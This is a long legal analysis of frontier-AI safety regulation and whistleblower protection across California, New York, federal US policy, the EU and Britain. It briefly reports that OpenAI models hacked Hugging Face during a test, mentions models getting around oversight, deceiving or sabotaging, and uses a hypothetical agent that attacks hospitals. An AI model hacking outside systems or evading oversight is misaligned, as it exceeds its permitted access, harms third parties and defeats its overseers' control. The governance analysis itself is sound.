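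- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies;
- how it reviews those judgements before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework;
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

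The act prescribes which subjects a company must address but lets the company decide how to address them. It does not require a board committee, a safety officer with a veto or an outside test. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on third parties by explaining that it rarely uses them. Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify": companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own controls and tries to check what they disclose.

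A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the change may take effect before the developer explains it.

A company must publish a report on each new model, but only when it deploys the model, meaning it makes the model available to outsiders for something other than development or evaluation. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

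A developer need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. Instead, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot request these summaries. Internal use can also be dangerous. For example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test.

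The 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrower for this reporting duty than in the whistleblower sections. A theft of model weights that caused $100 million of property damage but no injuries would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the developer would not have to report it.

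Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the rule is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, it also covers press releases and interviews.

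Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not specify how to count violations. A developer that releases a model without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation, or one for every day the model stayed available. A single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties and face no penalty under the act for breaching them, although the attorney general might be able to sue them under the Unfair Competition Law.

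### What the duty yields at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* predates SB 53 but covers many of the same subjects. It sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. A model that reaches the High level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development too.

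OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees outside the group can report suspected breaches under the company's whistleblower policy.

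The framework ends with a log of changes. The April 2025 version, for example, stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If OpenAI used that clause, it could argue that it was following its framework and had not changed it.

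OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the California law without threatening severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

The wording of the framework has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework promised. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group read the framework as requiring extra protection against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating. OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified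 in its safety report on the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

If that clarification narrowed the promise, OpenAI had arguably changed its framework and had to publish a new version with a justification. It had no such duty if the clarification only explained what the promise had always meant. Ambiguity helps a developer in such a dispute because the attorney general has to prove an actual breach. It helps less against a whistleblower, who needs only reasonable cause to believe there was one.

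### New York's RAISE Act

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The bill they had passed that June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to SB 53.

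| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
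| Who can sue for penalties | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
| Protection for staff who report | Special rules for safety staff | None in the act |

New York's new office may matter more than the state's larger penalties. The office can make rules, and large developers must register their ownership with it and help fund it. It is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, whereas in California incident reports go to an emergency agency that does not normally supervise companies.

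An early draft of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to retaliate against staff who reported a serious risk, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The removal matters less because New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already protects employees and contractors who report dangers. However, section 740 generally requires people to try to alert their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. The removed clause would also have made it clearer to AI staff that the law protected them.

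Both states' laws would lose much of their force if Congress passed the House draft's three-year ban on state regulation of AI development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that asks developers for four layers of control. The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX replaced xAI on the list of companies.

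| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
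| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord goes beyond SB 53 by asking companies to have specific bodies instead of describing what they already do. Reports made directly to independent directors could be valuable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. Directors who had heard those concerns could have asked management to act on them.

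The commitments are loose, though. The White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to check against. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

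Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. A court would be unlikely to treat it as a contract, because the government is not known to have promised the companies anything in return. Missing the New Year's Day deadline for hiring an auditor would not by itself break any law.

### How a voluntary promise could become enforceable

A company takes on more legal risk when it tells people that it has kept a promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has applied it to voluntary schemes before. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement, which ran from 2000 to 2015, American companies could choose to declare that they met European privacy principles, and the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that did so falsely. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind.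 Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken such an order.

The FTC may be reluctant to bring a case over the accord. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, who was the FTC's chairman in January, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the dates. He knows what the companies promised, but a lawsuit would reflect badly on an arrangement he helps to run.

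State attorneys general can act without the administration's approval. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist alleged that Nike had lied in press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, so consumer-protection law could apply to them even though they were not ordinary advertisements. An AI developer's announcement that an auditor had approved its controls is similar, since it might persuade a cautious business to buy. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the attorney general to seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's courts have counted each person deceived as a separate violation. For a company with millions of customers, the total could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty.

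California sued OpenAI on 15 November after an investigation in which it subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The case could show how judges treat a gap between a developer's public assurances and its internal practice. A private class action over the Hugging Face hack alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law.

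Investors can sue over a false statement if it would matter to a reasonable investor and the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "safety is our priority", but specific statements are riskier because they can be proved false. A company is much safer saying "We aim to convene a committee" than "We hired an independent auditor in December". The coal company Massey Energy told investors that its safety record was improving before a 2010 explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. A judge let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. All of the signatories except OpenAI are listed companies or belong to one, but OpenAI can still be liable for deceiving investors who buy its shares privately.

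SB 53's own rule on false statements avoids several of these difficulties. The attorney general does not have to show that a customer or investor relied on the statement or lost money. A large developer could violate the rule merely by falsely announcing that outside auditors had found its protections against biological weapons effective. The rule would not apply to signatories that are not frontier developers, which could include Nvidia because it is mainly a chipmaker.

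A company could also make its promise binding by copying it into its SB 53 framework. It would then be legally required to hire the auditor, and could owe up to $1 million if it did not. It could later remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification. Developers must already explain under the act how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the accord is a plausible example. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against copying the promise, because breaking it carries less legal risk if it stays only in the accord.

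The difference also matters to employees. An engineer who finds that the company never hired the auditor it promised can report a violation of state law only if the promise is in the framework or the company has told the public that the auditor exists.

### Auditors by law and evaluators by contract

The House draft, the Great American AI Act, would make independent audits a federal legal duty. The accord's auditors are in a weaker position because a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can end the arrangement without breaking any law. A statute can also set rules on who qualifies as independent, which matters when the company under review chooses and pays the auditor. But the draft would preempt state law, a serious drawback to set against these improvements in auditing.

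Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside their companies under contract. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI's arrangement includes more organisations than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger on publication, because "confidential information" can cover almost anything a company has not already made public, and a delay could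 matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model due for release the following week.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. Bank examiners work for the government, a bank cannot ask them to leave, and obstructing them can be a crime. Their agencies can also order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs the company's continued cooperation to obtain them.

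State law gives evaluators some indirect help. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, so the public would learn if they had no role. The rule on misleading statements limits how the company can use redactions. If it removed an evaluator's most serious finding about a catastrophic risk and then advertised the rest of the report as a clean result, the attorney general could argue that the advertisement was misleading, even if every published sentence was true.

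The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI might present these arrangements as meeting the December deadline. METR would then assess two competitors under different publication terms, so a milder report would not necessarily mean a safer company.

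## European Union and United Kingdom rules

Most large American developers also employ people in Europe and sell their models there. European Union (EU) law protects more kinds of people who report breaches of AI law than California law does, and it lets a regulator examine models and fine their developers. Britain's whistleblower law dates from 1998 and does not mention AI, but it protects people who report danger even if nobody has broken a law.

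### The Whistleblower Directive

An EU directive requires member states to pass laws that meet a common minimum standard. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, gave them until December 2021 to protect people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and data protection.

The EU Whistleblower Directive applies to anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, shareholders, directors, volunteers and unpaid trainees. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The ban on retaliation extends to the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives, and to anyone who helped the whistleblower in confidence. The Directive covers contracted red-teamers, whom California's SB 53 leaves out. It would probably also cover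 an outside evaluator's staff if they worked in the EU, because the breach may be at another organisation that the person deals with through work.

The Directive defines a breach as an act that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, so exploiting a loophole can still be a breach. A whistleblower may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of this kind.

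Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. A whistleblower can instead report directly to a public authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Whistleblowers who report anonymously are still protected if they are later identified.

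The Directive also protects people who go public, which neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal bill S.1792 does, but only in one of these situations:

- The whistleblower has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
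- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

An AI researcher with evidence that a company was about to release a model without legally required safeguards might be able to rely on the second condition. A general warning that the industry is heading for disaster would not qualify, because it does not identify a breach.

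The Directive's rule on proof is more generous to whistleblowers than California's. A whistleblower has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, Devin Kim first has to show that his reports contributed to his dismissal, although xAI would then need clear and convincing evidence to defend itself. The Directive lets national law decide how strong the employer's evidence must be.

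An employee cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement. A protected report can lawfully include trade secrets if the whistleblower reasonably believes that revealing them is necessary to expose the breach. Courts must be able to order temporary relief while a case continues, as well as full compensation. The Directive does not set compensation amounts, and European courts rarely award punitive damages of the kind Kim wants.

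### Reporting a breach of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. From 2 August 2026, it extends the protections of the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the Directive did not automatically protect them before that date.

The EU amended the act shortly before this deadline through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the general starting date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the whistleblower clause.

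The act's most demanding duties for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must test the model for dangers, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks makes it harder for a very dangerous model to be lawful. In California, a researcher who thinks a safeguard is too weak has to find a broken promise in the developer's framework or predict a catastrophe in order to report it. In the EU, the same researcher can report a suspected failure to mitigate a systemic risk, which would breach the act itself.

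The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. An employee can still warn that a planned release is very likely to break the law, but would find it harder to report a danger from a model that the company meant to keep for its own use. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the act.

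The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has an online form for whistleblowers. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can stay anonymous while they send reports and documents in any EU language and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. eucrim reports that the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 whether it can handle the case. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so whistleblowers do not have to tell their employer first. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint form for members of the public.

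### Whether staff in California can rely on it

The AI Act binds any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore know about a breach, and the AI Office's description of its reporting form does not exclude people outside Europe.

Protection from dismissal is much less likely to apply in California. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the act, the Directive protects people whose professional relationship is governed by EU law. The Directive has no explicit rule about where a person must work, but it takes effect through national laws, and a European court would have little reason to apply one of them to a contract between a Californian engineer and a Californian employer.

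California law would not protect the engineer either, because section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of European law and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among its permitted recipients. The engineer's only protection would be anonymity, which might not last long if only a few colleagues had seen the same test results. The engineer would be safer reporting to California's attorney general if the same facts also showed that the developer had broken its SB 53 framework.

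### Who is responsible for risk under the Code of Practice

The AI Act tells developers to manage systemic risk but gives little detail on how to organise the company to do it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies more. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and the code is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter asks developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk between four roles:

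| Role | Who should hold it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | Manage the risks their own work creates and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products | Carry out risk assessments and monitor how the company manages risk |
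| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Tell the board or independent body whether the process is adequate |

A developer may organise itself differently, but if it adopts this structure and the structure suits its risks, it is presumed to have met this part of the code. Smaller companies can give some of the roles to individual board members or executives.

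The most important feature is the separation between the second and third roles, which prevents an executive under pressure to launch a product from being the only one who monitors whether it is safe. SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance but would let one person do both jobs. The White House accord is not known to require this separation either.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could plausibly fill the oversight role. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits less well because its trustees choose directors and do not supervise the company's risk assessments.

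The board's oversight must also cover whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team cannot test a model properly without access to the model and the chips to run it. The code does not specify amounts, so a company can argue that a small team is enough.

Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists seven signs of one, including that staff are free to challenge decisions, that surveys show they feel able to raise concerns, and that the company makes its whistleblower policy readily available. The last sign is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. This goes further than the Directive because it covers risks as well as breaches, but it is only an example of good practice, and a dismissed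 employee could not sue over it.

The code is also stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. California allows 15 days in most cases, and its law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The hack is the kind of event that the code requires signatories to report within five days, although a developer might argue that the act's exclusion for testing before release still applied.

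### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of its AI code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would hold back innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either.

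Signing the code does not change a developer's duties under the act. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and the European Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they follow the code. Meta, which did not sign, has to show that it complies in some other way, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Digital Omnibus says that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company is obeying the act. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it valid across the EU. The AI Office could therefore still find that a developer had broken the act despite following the code.

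A company that breaks the code does not automatically breach the AI Act. An employee who discovers that the person monitoring risk also runs product development would need to explain why this made the company's risk assessment or mitigation inadequate. A researcher in California who objects to the breach of a voluntary safety policy is in a similar position, except that the employee in Europe can tie the complaint to a general duty already in the AI Act.

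Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made in the code of practice.

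None of these fines is for retaliation. The Directive requires member states to set their own penalties for employers that punish whistleblowers or try to stop them from reporting. If a developer hid a dangerous test result and dismissed the person who revealed it, the AI Office could deal with the hidden result, but the employee would have to take the dismissal to a national court.

### Unfair dismissal in Britain

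Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never had to adopt it. British employees still start with more protection against dismissal than Californians because Britain does not have at-will employment. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee with two years' service can challenge a dismissal as unfair in an employment tribunal. The employer must show that it had a fair reason, such as misconduct, poor performance or redundancy, and must have acted reasonably in dismissing the employee for it.

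In a misconduct case, the tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed the accusation, had reasonable grounds for it and investigated properly. If Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked in London for two years, OpenAI would normally have had to tell them what they were accused of and listen to their answers before deciding. Wang could have argued that no reasonable employer would dismiss someone for one accidental click that she reported within minutes. The company could still have won, because tribunals ask whether the employer's decision fell within a range of reasonable responses, not whether they would have made the same one.

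The main award for unfair dismissal in Britain is capped at a year's pay or about £120,000, whichever is lower, which is modest by the standards of AI salaries. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to remove this cap on 1 January 2027 and reduce the qualifying period for claims to six months. Without the cap, a senior researcher's claim could be worth far more, especially if it included lost equity, although many share schemes try to exclude such losses.

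### A danger that breaks no British law

Whistleblowers do not have to complete a qualifying period, and their compensation is not capped. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who discloses information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing. The list includes past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual", so a disclosure can qualify even if only one person is endangered and no law is broken.

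The word "likely" could cause difficulty for a researcher who thinks a model has only a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, because tribunals have generally read it as meaning more probable than not. But the statute requires only that someone is likely to be put in danger, not that they are likely to be harmed, and releasing a model with a one-in-ten chance of killing people arguably puts them in danger. The researcher also needs to give specific facts. A test result would qualify, but "This company is reckless" probably would not.

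Another item on the list covers breaches of legal obligations, including obligations under foreign law. A researcher in London who told a manager that the company was breaking the EU's AI Act could therefore claim protection in a British tribunal, but a colleague in San Francisco who reported the same breach could not rely on section 1102.5.

A disclosure to the employer is the easiest to protect. If the employer has authorised a procedure for raising concerns with someone else, a disclosure under that procedure counts as one to the employer. This could help staff whose job includes talking to outside evaluators. A London researcher in Korbak's position who passed a safety concern to METR through an approved process might have made a protected disclosure, which California law would not recognise as protected. The argument would fail if the researcher went outside the process, as OpenAI says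 its staff did.

Workers can also go to members of Parliament and to regulators on an official list, such as the Health and Safety Executive. To use a listed regulator, a worker has to match the danger to one of the subjects on the list, which the government did not write with AI models in mind. Disclosures to journalists and others must meet stricter conditions. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually either have raised the matter with the employer or a listed regulator first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser if the matter is exceptionally serious.

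A contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure. The lifetime non-disparagement clauses in some Google DeepMind contracts therefore could not stop a former employee from reporting a dangerous model to a listed regulator, but they might still discourage ordinary criticism.

British law is weaker than the Directive in its rules on proof and its coverage of contractors. A dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it, and an employee with less than two years' service must prove that. The law covers agency staff and many people who do work personally for a company, but probably not a consultant who runs a genuine business with several clients.

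### Google DeepMind's union

Some staff at Google DeepMind in London want a say in what the company builds, which whistleblower law does not give them. On 12 November 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied on their behalf to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over union recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, the unions want the committee to confirm they have enough support for a ballot. If the staff vote in favour, Google will have to recognise the unions.

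The application followed talks about voluntary recognition. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said managers had "refused to come to the table" and left the matter to human resources. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

The number of people involved is unclear. WIRED reported about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gave 1,200 on 1 December and said the vote would take place soon. A simple majority of those who vote would be enough, but the organisers hope that more than half the staff will take part. No result was public by early December.

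Many supporters joined because they object to military uses of DeepMind's technology, particularly by Israel in Gaza. Steinhorn reports that they want an agreement letting staff refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing. Staff with non-competes could resign in protest instead, but they would then be restricted from working for competitors.

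Winning the ballot would not guarantee them that right. When the committee orders recognition, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to discuss more, so Google could lawfully refuse to bargain about military contracts. To get the subject onto the agenda, the unions would have to use their influence over pay and hours or threaten to strike. British law permits strikes only over disputes that relate mainly to employment matters, and a right to refuse certain work is easier to present as an employment matter than a demand that Google cancel a contract.

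Even so, recognition would give DeepMind's staff a union that management must deal with, which the Google employees dismissed in 2024 lacked. British law also forbids employers to dismiss people, whatever their length of service, for belonging to a union or taking part in its activities at an appropriate time.

*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect gained this access without seeking recognition at DeepMind.

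### One dangerous model in London and Paris

Suppose the developer of the AI agent that attacks hospitals has offices in London and Paris. As before, the developer's tests suggest that one attack would injure 40 patients, which is below SB 53's threshold, and the developer believes it has complied with every law. A safety researcher who joined the London office eight months ago tells a manager that the agent should not go on sale. A self-employed red-teamer in Paris sends the test results to the AI Office. The developer dismisses the researcher and ends the red-teamer's contract early.

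The researcher has not worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim before 2027. The whistleblower claim is much better because the test results are specific, they show a danger to patients' health, and the manager represents the employer. It makes no difference that the agent is lawful or that 40 is fewer than 50. The hard part is proving that the warning was the main reason for the dismissal. The researcher has seven days after losing the job to ask the tribunal for interim relief. If the claim looks likely to succeed, the tribunal can order the developer to keep paying the researcher until the final hearing.

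The red-teamer benefits from a better rule on proof. They made a report and the developer ended their contract, which the Directive lists as a form of retaliation, so the developer must justify its decision. The two sides will argue over whether the report concerned a breach. The red-teamer can say that selling an agent known to attack hospitals would violate the duty to mitigate systemic risk. They need only reasonable grounds for that belief, so they could keep their protection even if the AI Office later decided the agent was lawful. The developer could reply that a danger to 40 people is serious but not systemic, or that the red-teamer knew the safeguards met the act's requirements.

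French law offers a second argument, because when France implemented the Directive in 2022, it kept a broader definition of whistleblowing that includes reports of a threat or harm to the public interest. Under that definition, the red-teamer would not need to show a breach. But French law lists EU bodies as recipients for breaches that the Directive covers, so a report to the AI Office about a danger that broke no law might have gone to the wrong place. It would have been safer to also send the report to France's Defender of Rights, a public body that can pass whistleblowers' reports to the right authority.

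If the two had swapped cities, the employee would have had the same protection in Paris as the red-teamer did, including the presumption of retaliation. The red-teamer might have had no protection in London, because a tribunal could decide that someone who tests models for several companies is running a business.

The report from Paris is also more likely to affect the agent itself. Once the agent is on the market, the Commission can demand the developer's test results and request the agent's withdrawal, and it can fine the developer for refusing. The researcher's manager in London may ignore the warning. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models, but by agreement with their developers.
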